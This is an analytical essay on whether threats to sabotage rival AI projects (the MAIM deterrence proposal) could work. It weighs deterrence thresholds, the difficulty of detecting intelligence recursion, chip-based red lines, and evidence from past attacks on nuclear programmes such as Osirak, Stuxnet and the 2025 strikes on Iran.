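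More watchers also make a mistaken attack more likely, because it takes only one nervous or badly informed government to launch one. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that states could miss a real advance or misread ordinary activity and sabotage it needlessly. If each of the seven watchers had an independent 2% chance per year of attacking a harmless project by mistake, the chance of at least one such attack would be 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13% a year, and about 76% over ten years. A developer that expects to be attacked whether or not it crosses the line also has less reason to stay behind it.

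If the watchers all misread the same evidence, the yearly chance of a mistaken attack falls back to 2%, but then seven states attack at once. A better safeguard would be a rule that no state attacks until two watchers have independently decided to. This cuts the yearly chance of a mistaken attack from 13% to about 0.8%, while the chance of stopping a dangerous project falls only from 0.85 to 0.78. That is too low to deter the developer, but an eighth watcher would raise it to 0.83, barely above the level needed. The rule works only if the two decisions are really independent, and they may not be if the states share an intelligence service or belong to the same alliance.

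### Seven conditions for deterrence

Abecassis takes a more traditional approach in MIRI's essay. He draws on works such as Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence* to list seven conditions that a deterrent threat must meet. Each corresponds to something in the model.

| Condition | Where it enters the model |
|---|---|
| 1. The unwanted act is impossible without crossing the red line | d, since a project that avoids the line provokes no response |
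| 2. The deterrer can monitor the red line | d, and the rival's belief q |
| 3. The deterrer can communicate the red line clearly | The developer's own estimate of s |
| 4. The deterrer's capability is credible | k, as the developer sees it |
| 5. The deterrer's will is credible | w, as the developer sees it |
| 6. The threat outweighs the potential net gains | s and L, compared with G |
| 7. The other side responds sufficiently to costs and benefits | Whether the developer makes the comparison at all |

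The developer acts on its own estimates, which may be wrong. If rivals had a 90% chance of stopping it but the developer put the chance at 50%, it would race and probably suffer the attack, which is worse for both sides than restraint. Delaney suggests American officials might make this kind of error because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so they might mistake a serious threat for another bluff.

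Abecassis thinks MAIM is weak on the sixth condition, which he calls potency. He expects sabotage to delay a project and make it more expensive without ensuring that it fails. He doubts that a delay would deter a state that believed, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do, that the stakes are total. The model supports this doubt. Raising the prize from 100 to 1,000 raises the threshold from 0.83 to 0.98, so sabotage has to be almost certain to work. At s = 0.24, the threatened loss has to exceed about 3,170.

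Abecassis concludes that the threat would have to include punishment, and that this would make the standoff much more dangerous. Adding punishment would also make the threat harder to believe, because attacks severe enough to frighten a state out of seeking world dominance would probably do serious harm to the attacker too. If E rises from 30 to 300, the rival won't attack unless D is above 500, even if it is certain that the project is dangerous. Raising L also tends to raise E, which lowers w.

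Hendrycks and his colleagues could answer that D is far above 500, because the rival fears for its survival. That works if both sides believe the stakes are total, but then G is enormous as well, because the belief that makes the threat credible also makes the prize irresistible. MAIM works best where the rival takes superintelligence more seriously than the developer does, for instance where the developer wants a commercial lead and the rival sees a bid for domination. Governments often misjudge one another in this way, but a deterrent that depends on the misjudgement could fail as soon as the developer came to agree with its rival about what the system could do.

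The seventh condition, risk aversion, is more favourable to MAIM. Abecassis notes that states are often risk-averse, and that a high chance of losing a huge investment might deter cautious leaders even if the average return was positive. Weighting losses twice as heavily as gains lowers the threshold from 0.83 to 0.71, and weighting them five times as heavily lowers it to 0.5. But risk aversion can't make a weak threat work, since at s = 0.24 the developer would hold back only if it weighted losses about sixteen times as heavily as gains.

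Actors may also respond less than the model assumes. Private companies do most AI development, and Abecassis suggests that a government might let them carry on because it feared that intervening would ruin its chances of winning. A company may also keep much of the prize while its government and its neighbours bear much of the damage. If the people deciding count only 5 of the loss, the threshold is 0.95. Domestic politics, leaders' personalities and a sense of crisis could also lead a government to take risks it would normally refuse. The uncertainty could make leaders cautious or convince them they had to move first, and Abecassis doesn't claim to know which.

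### If halting costs as much as sabotage

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) dispute the model's assumption that a developer loses nothing by holding back. They argue that halting a programme would impose "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", because either way the state loses the programme. If so, even a credible threat might fail to deter the state.

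To see how serious this is, let c be the cost of halting. The developer now races if

s < (G + c)/(G + L)

If halting costs the developer nothing (c = 0), the threshold is 0.83, as before. It rises to 0.92 when c is 10 and to exactly 1 when c is 20, the same as L, so the developer then races unless sabotage is certain. The threshold is 1 for any L as long as c equals L, because the developer loses as much by halting as by being sabotaged, and racing gives it a chance to finish.

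Rehman and colleagues are right that a threat to take away only the forbidden project is weak. But a state usually keeps more by halting than it would after an attack. It keeps its chips, its researchers and its ordinary AI business, and it doesn't have to explain an attack on a data centre to its citizens. It would lose even more in an attack that reached the higher rungs of the escalation ladder. So L is probably larger than c, though the difference might be too small to matter against a prize of 100.

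Whether the rival's project also stops probably matters more. A state that stops alone may give its competitor the lead, which would make c very large. If both stop, neither has to fear the other's victory, and halting may be better than a race with an uncertain result. Delaney thinks that a China worried enough to sabotage American AI would probably also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. He adds that the United States could still achieve most of its objectives if both countries remained significant powers.

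If mutual restraint is worth a positive amount R, the threshold falls to (G − R)/(G + L). At s = 0.24 and L = 20, R has to be above 71.2, so a threat that weak works only if restraint is very attractive. If L is 100, an R of just over 52 is enough. That combination looks easier to arrange than threatening a loss of 317 and offering nothing. It is also consistent with Schelling's point that a threat needs an implied promise. In Tan's model, with the numbers used earlier, sharing the prize removes the suicide region once the second state can expect about 48% of it, because coming second is then no longer much worse than coming first.

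The promise has to be credible too. Delaney doubts that a state could make a promise that would still bind it after it won an overwhelming advantage, since the usual international pressures would no longer work on it. He suggests that the United States could write into its AI systems' specifications that they must not help it overthrow foreign governments, but he expects it to be reluctant to restrict itself that much. A mutual slowdown avoids this problem because neither side gains such an advantage, but each side needs to be able to check that the other has slowed down.

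### Deterring part of a project

Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection by arguing for partial deterrence, in which threats against the riskiest methods push a determined developer towards safer ones. Steering a developer is much easier than stopping it. Suppose the developer also has a slower method that rivals mostly tolerate, worth 60 if it finishes and with a 5% chance of sabotage. This method returns 56 on average. The recursion returns 71.2 at s = 0.24, so the developer still prefers it, but the slower method becomes the better choice once s for the recursion passes about 0.37. Deterring the developer from the project altogether would take an s of 0.83. Rivals could raise s to 0.37 by increasing their willingness to sabotage the recursion from 0.5 to about 0.77, if the developer believed that they would ignore everything else.

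The result depends on whether the slower method is good enough to tempt the developer and whether rivals can tell the two methods apart from outside. If they can't, the slower project faces the same 0.24 chance of sabotage as the recursion, its return drops to 40.8, and the threshold for switching rises to about 0.49. Indiscriminate threats therefore weaken the reason to choose the safer method. The slower method must also actually be safer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* considers a standoff based on sabotage likely to be safer than an international arms race, but warns that states could still build misaligned systems under it.

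A developer could instead spend money on protection, which, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, leaves less for research. If the protection works, though, the developer can then run the recursion. Its rivals gain time, which is useful if they or anyone else can do something with it.

Abecassis also reports delays in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players act out an AI race. American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides kept developing AI, but more slowly. He had not seen espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt development in any game, though he admits that the sample is small. The model gives the same pattern if a developer can start again after an attack. At s = 0.24, the chance that the developer finishes within three attempts is 1 − 0.24³, or nearly 99%.

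*Against racing to AGI* argues that deterrence has an advantage over racing because it slows both sides. Each state's threats slow the other's work, so neither has to speed up. This holds if sabotage affects both states about equally. If one has more data centres or better defences, sabotage changes who is ahead, and the state falling behind may think it has to act quickly or lose.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Root (2026), models the United States and China as players in a series of games. In the first game, which they play once, cooperation by both produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for both to sabotage. The following payoffs, which are not Root's, show how this can happen. Suppose each country would grow by 10 without sabotage, and sabotage reduces the saboteur's growth by 1 and its rival's by 4.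 If each country values a loss to its rival half as much as an equal gain of its own, sabotage gives it a benefit worth 2 for a loss of 1, whatever the rival does. Both therefore sabotage, and each grows by 5 instead of 10.

The players in Root's game carry out sabotage, which a successful MAIM standoff would avoid. MAIM depends on a state being able to escape sabotage by holding back. If sabotage benefits each side whether or not the other holds back, restraint offers no protection, and the threat gives neither side a reason to change its behaviour. Cheap, covert cyberattacks fit this description better than missile strikes do, because a state can deny them and may see little reason to reserve them for when a rival crosses a red line.

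Root then adds repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike, and powerful new weapons that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and finds that each worsens competition and instability. The result for repeated play is surprising because the prospect of future rounds helps players cooperate in many games. Root finds that adding accumulating dangers common to both countries, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation, could instead create the conditions for cooperating on nonproliferation. Tan finds that the threat of a shared catastrophe has no such effect once a race is under way and each side expects the other to deploy. If both are right, fear of a common disaster is most useful early, while each government still thinks the other might stop.

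## Can rivals recognise a dangerous AI project in time?

A threat of sabotage needs a red line that both sides can see. A developer that doesn't know which act would provoke an attack has no reason to avoid that act. Its rivals must notice that it has crossed the line early enough for an attack to help. In the model above, poor information about the project lowers d, the chance of detection, and distorts q, the rival's belief that the project is dangerous. A distorted q can cause an attack as easily as prevent one.

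### Why recursion is an awkward line

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) draw the line for dangerous projects at intelligence recursion, which goes beyond the AI-assisted research people do now. A state could then threaten projects that attempt recursion and leave translation software and drug discovery alone. Hendrycks has since described the line as thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. He expects this to take months, long enough for rivals to detect and interrupt it.

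Abecassis, in the MIRI essay, doubts that anyone could police this line. AI tools speed up researchers a little more with each new model, so a company could reach full automation through a series of small steps. It could also get there without aiming at recursion, because frontier models improve at many things together. A model built to write better software will probably be better at AI research too. A line around the relevant abilities would therefore catch most leading models, including ones that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to spare.

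Developers can't say in advance how capable a model will be. Abecassis notes that they haven't been able to predict even how well their next model will find software vulnerabilities. A model's abilities also grow after its main training run, as developers train it further or connect it to tools and to software that manages long tasks. An inspector who tested the model when that run ended might miss much of what it would later do. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge the model's abilities from a distance, partly by interpreting conversations among the developer's staff, who are uncertain themselves.

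Rivals may also have too little time to act once a project crosses the line. Nuclear inspectors use "breakout time" to mean how long a country with a civilian programme would need to make enough material for a bomb. Abecassis thinks the equivalent for AI could be extremely short, because the systems a company legitimately uses to write software might also design a decisive weapon.

Some arithmetic supports him. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, says that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole. If AI does a share f of the research m times faster than people, and people do the rest at the old pace, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

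1 / ((1 − f) + f/m)

Suppose AI does its share of research work 100 times as fast as people would. When it does half the work, research goes about twice as fast. At 90% it goes about nine times as fast, at 99% about fifty times, and at 100% a hundred times. Most of the acceleration comes at the end, so a rival that waited for a dramatic change of pace would get little warning. But a red line set at full autonomy would miss a developer whose staff still did a tenth of the work, though it could already be moving nine times as fast as before. Real research won't follow these figures exactly, because experiments take computing time that faster thinking can't remove.

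METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, made a related criticism of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that Anthropic's case for the safety of Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models missed the possibility that R&D could speed up substantially before it is fully automated. A red line that covers only full automation has the same gap.

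### Four problems of observation

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks, in his AI Frontiers essay on observability, that *Superintelligence Strategy* relies too much on computing power, chips and data centres to judge a rival's progress. These are visible and worth tracking, but progress also comes from new algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient use of data, which leave much less physical evidence. He would also track talent and energy.

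Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, a model that a Chinese company released in January 2025. DeepSeek had spent considerably less money and used much less infrastructure than American companies needed for frontier models, which its developers partly credited to better algorithms. Arnold cites a report that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, as did many leading AI developers. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, records that R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, though it didn't surpass it. An intelligence service that can miss a rival catching up might also miss one pulling ahead, though a recursion would probably need far more computing power than R1 did.

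A rival could also test the models that a developer releases, and many Chinese companies let anyone download theirs. But Stanford HAI reports that models now get close to the maximum score within months on tests meant to stay difficult for years, and that some benchmarks have error rates of up to 42%. Leaderboards where people vote for the better of two answers are even weaker evidence of research ability. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 on one of them and Alibaba's scored 1,449. Under the chess formula behind such ratings, voters would prefer the Anthropic model about 58% of the time. A government could learn almost nothing from that gap about whether either company is automating its research, and the most dangerous model might be one that its developer never released.

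Speed is the second problem. MAIM depends on rivals having time to see a breakthrough coming and act on it, and Arnold fears that rapid progress would leave them none. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a fast takeoff, which would last minutes, hours or days. Delay would matter even in a much slower recursion. If research were running at ten times its normal pace, a project would make two and a half years of ordinary progress in the three months a rival took to recognise it.

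Arnold also argues that decentralisation makes dangerous projects harder to detect. He counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some of them spread over several sites, and several more in allied European countries. He thinks China can monitor its rivals more easily for now, because American laboratories are lax about security and open societies restrict their own counterintelligence. The leading Chinese companies work closely with a government that can watch its own citizens much more freely. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect AI-assisted verification to help once AI development needs less centralisation or less computing power. Arnold replies that those tools don't exist yet, and that rivals might need them before they do.

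Fourth, spying can itself provoke a conflict. A spy with enough access to check whether a rival has started a recursion can also steal the rival's methods, and the rival can't easily tell which the spy came for. During the Cold War the superpowers tacitly tolerated a good deal of espionage, but it was still dangerous. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. Arnold also expects states to spread false information that understates their progress, and a state that feared sabotage would have good reason to do so.

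These problems lead to two kinds of error. In a false positive, a state sees a danger that isn't there. Arnold imagines American analysts who notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. In a false negative, a state misses a real danger, such as a powerful new model architecture. A state that suspects a rival is close to building a dangerous AI has to choose between waiting for better evidence and attacking.

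| | The state waits | The state attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The rival is close to superintelligence | A false negative: the rival may gain lasting dominance or lose control of its system | Sabotage may stop the project, at the risk of retaliation |
| The rival is not close | Nothing happens, though the suspicion remains | A false positive: an unprovoked attack that may start a conflict |

Better intelligence reduces both errors, but when recursions are rare, even good intelligence produces many false alarms. Suppose a rival watches 1,000 large AI projects, and 50 of them are recursions. Its analysts raise the alarm for 90% of the recursions and 10% of the harmless projects. That gives 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so an alarm has only a 32% chance of being right. With the numbers used earlier, a rival would need to be more than 50% sure before it attacked, so an alarm alone would not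 be enough. If it feared ten times as much harm, it would need to be only 5% sure, so an alarm would be enough, and about two thirds of the resulting attacks would hit harmless projects.

A second source of evidence, equally accurate and independent of the first, would raise the chance that a project flagged by both was a recursion to 81%. This is why Arnold's longer list of indicators is valuable. But chip purchases, data centre construction and electricity use aren't independent, because an ordinary cloud business raises all of them.

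Hendrycks and Khoja treat poor visibility as a danger of the AI race, not of MAIM. But until governments can see rival projects more clearly, MAIM's central threat has to rely on the same poor evidence.

### What the 2026 figures would tell a rival

In 2026, Anthropic published several measures of how much of its research AI does, and they show how the proposed line might look in practice. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the company's R&D Automation Index, which rates work on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. At AL0, AI plays no part. At AL3, it collaborates and can do large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it does everything from finding the problem to testing and deploying a solution, with nobody involved. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI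 research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, but had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

Intelligence recursion corresponds roughly to AL5 throughout the research process, so on that reading Anthropic had not reached it by August. How close it was is much harder to say. Suppose Claude led 1% of the work in February. If that share keeps growing by the same number of percentage points each month, Claude will lead 90% of the work in about fifteen months. If it follows an S-shaped curve, as the spread of new technologies often does, the same figures imply about five and a half months. Neither calculation gives a date for AL5, because a company might keep supervising its AI systems for years, or might stop within weeks if a competitor did.

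Anthropic's other figures on how much AI speeds up its work vary. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR distrusts such surveys because its research found that people struggle to judge how much AI helps them. By August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company's Risk Report said that AI had made internal research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

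The figures of eight times, four times and less than twice measure different things, and all three could be roughly right. Under Amdahl's law, the steps that AI doesn't speed up limit the overall gain. Claude can write code far faster than people can review it, and Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck. But a foreign intelligence service might see only one of these figures. It might conclude that recursive self-improvement was beginning if it learned only that engineers were producing eight times as much code, or that there was plenty of time if it read only the risk report.

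The ratings are uncertain. Anthropic built its index from internal records such as Slack messages, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged that there are no standard methods and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. Even if another company published the same kind of figure, a rival couldn't safely compare the two. Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* points out that Anthropic also didn't say how close its systems were to recursive self-improvement.

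Even METR, an independent evaluator that gets cooperation from developers that no hostile intelligence service could expect, has had difficulty measuring recent models. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the figure was at least 16 hours, at the upper end of what its tasks could measure. In June 2026 it published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but said they were not robust.

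Hendrycks's line is thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research. The number of systems is the easiest part to see, but it is no longer much of a warning sign. By August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, with people supervising. An outsider who saw the servers and the electricity bill couldn't tell whether people were still supervising.

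From this evidence, a foreign government could reasonably conclude that AI was taking over more of the research, that Anthropic had not yet fully automated it, and that nobody knew how long this would remain so. That might justify talks or better surveillance, but it would give little help in choosing the month for an attack. Even this limited evidence depends on a company publishing its figures voluntarily. If foreign governments used such figures to pick targets, companies would have good reason to understate them or stop publishing them.

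### Ambiguity, time and inspection

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line can work without being precise. The United States hasn't said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Laws often forbid what is not "reasonable" and still constrain behaviour. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat triggered by a term as vague as "AGI" would be useless, but they think governments could start with an ambiguous line and sharpen it by talking to one another.

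The comparison with cyberattacks is only partly convincing. If an attack blacked out the eastern United States, everyone would know that something terrible had happened, and the doubt would be about the American response. Similarly, in Abecassis's example of Taiwan, the United States won't say whether it would fight for the island, but everyone would notice an invasion. With a recursion, the doubt is about whether it has happened at all. A developer could cross the line in good faith, and a rival could punish it for work the developer considered routine. The legal comparison has a similar weakness. A court decides after the event what was reasonable, but no court would settle a dispute between the United States and China over whether a training run was a recursion.

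Vague red lines restrain cautious developers, who need it least, more than bold ones. A cautious company that knows only that some degree of automation would provoke an attack may stop well short of the level most likely to trigger one. A bolder company will treat the same vagueness as room to advance, especially after several small steps have gone unpunished.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, not the days or weeks that critics fear. If so, rivals would have plenty of time to interrupt it, but only if they knew it had started. A rival that needs three months to detect the recursion, one month to convince its leaders and two months to prepare an attack could stop a recursion that takes a year, but not one that takes four months. The projections also concern something that has never happened, and a deterrent shouldn't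 depend on the slower ones being right.

The best reply from proponents of deterrence is that inspections could help states define the red line more precisely or move it. Even if recursion proved too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, inspections would let states commit to earlier lines with more room for error. But states are supposed to obtain those inspections by threatening sabotage.

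Abecassis calls it circular to rely on threats to win inspections. A state can't credibly threaten to punish a rival for crossing a line unless it can see the crossing, and it needs inspections to see it. He suggests the state could instead threaten things it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or assets with no connection to AI. He says this appears to be unprecedented, and he expects states to resist it as blackmail. He adds that information from a state that had accepted inspections under such pressure would need the closest scrutiny.

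Governments can learn something about rival AI projects without inspections, since they can already see large data centres from space and steal secrets from poorly guarded laboratories. This limited information might support an imprecise threat, which might win a first inspection and so allow a more precise threat. But the early stages would be the most dangerous, because an imprecise threat also endangers harmless projects. A refusal to admit inspectors would also be hard to interpret. A company might refuse in order to protect trade secrets, and a frightened rival might take the refusal as a sign of guilt, as American officials did with Iraq's obstruction of inspectors before the 2003 invasion.

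### Drawing the line at chips and computing power

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the gathering of large numbers of them in data centres. Governments would then be deterring the conditions for advanced AI development instead of trying to detect one kind of research as it happens. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked on the same principle. It capped uranium enrichment at 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% needed for a weapon, and aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Inspectors could check the enrichment limit by measuring the uranium, without having to judge whether Iran intended to build a weapon.

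Counting chips is a promising way to spot a dangerous project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that states can probably see a good deal of one another's AI development currently, because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but warns that this may change. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose tracking high-end chips, including by geolocation. They intend this mainly to keep chips from terrorists and smugglers, but the location records would also help a rival watch for a recursion.

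Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that governments could learn roughly where large numbers of chips are sooner than they could learn what those chips are computing. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in September 2025 that recent work on location checks and AI-assisted inspections gave an "early yet promising picture" of how governments could carry them out. Anthropic was less hopeful in June 2026. It argued that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, that they use general-purpose equipment, and that whoever continued secretly during a pause could take the lead. It cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as proof that states can verify agreements about complex technologies, but said such arrangements took decades to build, longer than it thinks the world has. Anthropic said that once systems for checking existed, it would pause if others verifiably did the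 same, and it promised research to help build those systems.

Outside evaluators could learn more by working inside the companies. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Anthropic plans to admit evaluators from several outside organisations and give them about the same access to internal processes, systems and data as its own employees have. Evaluators with that access could probably tell whether people were still directing the research. But Beijing would have little reason to trust evaluators chosen by an American company, and Washington would be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors into the company's systems. The arrangement would reassure a rival only if both sides had inspectors they trusted and Chinese laboratories admitted them too.

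A limit on computing power would also need regular revision, because better algorithms can reduce the number of chips a project needs. DeepSeek-R1 was a warning of this. Suppose that better algorithms cut the chips needed for a given result by two-thirds every year. A limit of 100,000 chips would have to fall to about 33,000 after one year, 11,000 after two and 3,700 after three to keep stopping the same project. By the third year, the limit might cover many ordinary businesses. It would also have to cover the running of finished models, because thousands of AI agents can do research without a large new training run, on servers that might otherwise answer customers' questions.

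Abecassis accepts that earlier red lines would delay some of AI's benefits. They would also demand more of states that already have huge data centres. Schelling thought compellence, or making an opponent act, was usually harder than deterrence. A threat that stops a country from building its first large data centre only has to preserve the current situation, whereas the United States would have to back down publicly if it agreed to close its existing ones.

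It is easier to see when a project has crossed an early line, but crossing it is weaker evidence of danger. If only one in twenty projects above a chip limit would ever lead to a recursion, a rival that attacked them all would be wrong nineteen times in twenty. Under the earlier numbers, where a catastrophe does 100 units of harm and escalation does 30, the rival wouldn't attack, and developers would know it. An agreement to declare every huge data centre could change this. At present, building one reveals very little about a country's intentions, because companies build them to serve customers. Once countries had promised to declare them, building one in secret would be strong evidence of a forbidden project, and a threat to disable it would be much easier to believe.

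## Can sabotage stop an AI project, and would a state attempt it?

A threat to disable a data centre will restrain its owner only if the owner thinks that an attack would work and that a rival would dare to launch one. The model above uses guesses for these two probabilities, k and w. The closest real-world evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes and from Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026.

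### How exposed AI projects are

The data centres that train frontier models are large, use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat, and much of their power and cooling equipment stands outdoors. Operators protect them with fences, cameras and strict access controls. But Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, points out that these measures guard against spies and saboteurs on the ground, not against attacks from the air.

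Hendrycks and colleagues think owners can do little to protect data centres from sabotage. They say that nothing can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles, and that one deep underground could take three to five times as long to build, adding several years. Building underground would also push the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars and leave less money for chips. Enlarging the site later to hold ten times as many chips would be prohibitively difficult. Rivals could sabotage it during the long construction, and hackers and disloyal employees would still threaten it afterwards.

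Chip factories are also among the proposed targets of covert sabotage. Few companies can make the chips that frontier models run on, and Taiwan is central to their production, so losing a few factories could set back AI development more than losing any one data centre. But this is a clumsy way to threaten a single project, because a chip shortage would also hurt hospitals, banks and the attacker's own companies, and at first would do little to a developer that already had its chips.

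One argument that sabotage would only delay an AI project is that much of the project would survive an attack. A trained model is a file, so a developer that keeps copies elsewhere would still have the model after losing its machines. Its researchers would also still know how they had built it. Wildeford and Delaney note that the owner could rebuild or move. Cloud computing and methods for training a model across several sites are making developers less dependent on any one building. A determined military project might go underground despite the expense.

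Delay can still be useful. If the American lead over China is about six months, an attack that delayed American developers by six months would erase it. If each attack delayed them by three months and China could manage one a year, the lead would be gone in two years. Neither country would have stopped developing AI, though, and the United States could attack Chinese projects in return.

In a comment beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay, one defender of MAIM argued that stealing a rival's model weights also counts as a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two states. This is a cheap way for a government to avoid falling behind. But the rival's project carries on, and a second state now has a copy of a model that may be dangerous. Theft therefore partly addresses the fear of domination, but not the fear that someone will lose control of an AI.

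The same defender conceded that AI projects might not always be so vulnerable, and suggested that states which valued the standoff could agree to keep their computing power in a few large places even after they no longer needed to. Each government would have to give up a cheap form of protection to stay vulnerable to its rival. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1972 to limit missile defences, but by then each already knew that it could not defend itself against the other's missiles.

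### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

States have often tried to stop a rival's weapons programme by force. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. These cases are the best available guide to whether sabotage works, although a uranium plant differs from an AI laboratory in many ways.

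The most famous case is Osirak, an Iraqi research reactor that Israeli aircraft destroyed in June 1981. American officials later credited the raid with sparing them a nuclear-armed Iraq in the Gulf War, and in 1991 Dick Cheney, then the defence secretary, thanked the pilots. Historians have been less sure, and Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which uses new Iraqi sources, found that the raid's effects were mixed. It forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route to a bomb, but it also set off a covert nuclear weapons programme that had not existed before. That programme was grossly inefficient, yet ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

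She concludes that preventive attacks can increase the long-term risk from the state attacked. Her case is strong for Osirak because Iraq had no weapons programme to delay, and the raid helped persuade its government to start one. Others had already questioned the raid's reputation as a success. *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann's study of whether bombing nuclear facilities affects proliferation, cites one article that puts the word "success" in quotation marks and another called *The Osirak Fallacy*.

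An attack on a commercial AI company could have a similar effect. If China disabled an American data centre because it suspected a recursion, the United States might respond by taking over the research, moving it somewhere secret and giving it a military budget. The new project might be slower, as Iraq's was, but the government would have a stronger motive to pursue it, and it would be harder to detect. The danger is greatest if China's suspicion was wrong, because the attack could then create the project it was meant to prevent.

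Analysts usually credit the Stuxnet cyberattack with wrecking about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Iran replaced them, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Stuxnet probably took years to prepare, and its makers could not easily use it again after security researchers exposed it in 2010. The attack shows that a state can get inside a well-guarded programme and do real damage without starting a war, but it is poor evidence that a state can stop a programme this way.

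Bombing did more in June 2025, when a 12-day campaign by Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one that Iran had only just declared. Before the campaign, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb within three to six months. Afterwards they estimated nine to twelve months, according to JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026), so the attacks had added about six months to the time Iran would need. Two months after a second war began on 28 February 2026, Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026) reported that the estimate had not changed, although the new attacks had concentrated on conventional military targets.

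The delay was short because Iran had already done much of the work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, estimated that Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Babel's *Iranʼs ability to create nuclear weapons has not diminished, even despite war* infers that only removing or destroying that stock would set the programme back much further. A trained AI model likewise holds the results of past work and is easy to move, and unlike uranium it is also easy to copy. A saboteur that destroyed a data centre but not every copy of the model would be in a similar position to the United States and Israel after June 2025. Its one advantage over them would be that a large model needs a lot of chips to run, and chips are harder to hide than Iran's 440 kilograms of uranium.

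These estimates measure how long Iran would need if it tried, and there is little sign that it has. NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reported that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council in late October 2026 that the agency had seen no repair or rebuilding at any of the damaged sites since June 2025. President Trump had repeatedly said that he was considering more strikes. The threat of repeated sabotage may therefore have done more to hold Iran back than the sabotage itself, which would support the case for MAIM. But Iran was also fighting a war and short of money, and it may have been working at sites nobody was watching.

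The IAEA can no longer rule that out. Its inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily before the attacks, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, and by November 2026 they still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. On 12 June 2025 Iran had told them about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and they planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing started that day. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

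The attacks on Iran ended most inspections there, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to win inspections. Iran now argues that it need not accept full monitoring while it is under threat of American attack, and it accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. Military action has twice followed IAEA findings. A government that had watched this might conclude that admitting inspectors helps an enemy choose its targets. Defenders of MAIM can fairly say that they want only the threat, and that a threat that worked would leave the inspectors in place. But a state that has to carry out its threat even once may know much less about its rival afterwards.

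### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

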